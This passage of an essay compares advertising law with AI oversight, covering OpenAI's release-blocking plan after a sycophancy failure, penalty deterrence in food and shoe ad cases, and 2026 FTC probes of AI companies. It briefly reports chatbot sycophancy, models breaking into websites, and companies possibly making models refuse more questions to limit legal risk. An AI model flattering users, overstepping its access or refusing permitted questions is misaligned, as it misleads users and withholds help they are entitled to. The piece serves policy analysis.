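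OpenAI said it would treat such behavior, along with problems with reliability or personality, as grounds to block a release, even if A/B results looked good and the concern rested on testers' impressions. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try models earlier, and describe each update's known limitations.

Letting testers block a release addresses the 2025 failure. It could also delay useful updates, and experts can be wrong about what users need. OpenAI committed to these changes but gave no measurement of their effect. The company could publish how often testers' concerns stopped a release that had won its A/B test. If that number stayed at zero over many updates, either the models had improved or the veto wasn't being used.

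OpenAI's testers also work for the company that profits from a popular model. A magazine that refused an advertisement could sell the space to another advertiser, whereas OpenAI gives up the whole gain in use that the A/B test predicted when it blocks a release.

### Liability

A penalty can deter a seller from making a false claim, but only if the expected penalty exceeds the expected profit. If a firm earns $10 million from a claim and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than $40 million to deter it.

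Actual penalties may be much lower than this. Rao and Wang roughly estimate that Kellogg's gained $105 million in revenue from the attentiveness claim, and the company later agreed to a $4 million fund to settle a class action. The revenue estimate may be too high, because the largest monthly loss Rao and Wang found for any of the four products was $3.82 million, or about $57 million over the fifteen months between the start of the claim and the FTC's order. But even $57 million in revenue would have covered the settlement at a 10% profit margin.

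Other companies paid more. Rhodes and Wilson report that Dannon paid $21 million to 39 US states over its health claims for Activia, and Skechers paid $40 million over a claim that its toning shoes helped people lose weight. Without knowing how much the companies earned from those claims, we can't tell whether the payments were large enough to deter other firms.

An FTC case can also hurt a company's share price, but Higgins and McChesney's *Why Wonder Bread Lost No Dough* notes that share prices don't fall when the FTC announces a case and its settlement together. The paper argues that many of the claims the FTC challenges don't matter to buyers, so a company loses little by dropping them. Some challenged claims must matter, given how much the four products' sales fell. But if many don't, regulators could win many cases without changing the claims that sell the most.

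The FTC is now using its power over unfair and deceptive practices to examine AI companies. In October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered marketing materials as well as security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). A group of state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

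Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies had also received demands, and that Anthropic warned investors of significant costs and possible changes to its models' design.

Much of this inquiry concerns security incidents, such as models breaking into websites, rather than persuasive answers. The request for marketing materials is closer to traditional advertising law. If a company advertises that its chatbot is safe for children, the FTC can ask what evidence it had. The substantiation rule fits a chatbot's own answers less well, because it covers claims about the product being advertised, and a wrong answer about the causes of a war isn't an advertisement. When a model writes an ad, though, the advertiser who runs it still needs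 evidence for the ad's claims.

Companies could respond to legal risk by making their models more accurate, but they could also add disclaimers or have the models refuse more questions. Raters and users tend to mark down refusals, so training a model to refuse more would conflict with training it to win their approval. Researchers could measure which response the inquiry produces by giving the same factual questions to successive models from companies under investigation and from other companies, and counting wrong answers and refusals separately.
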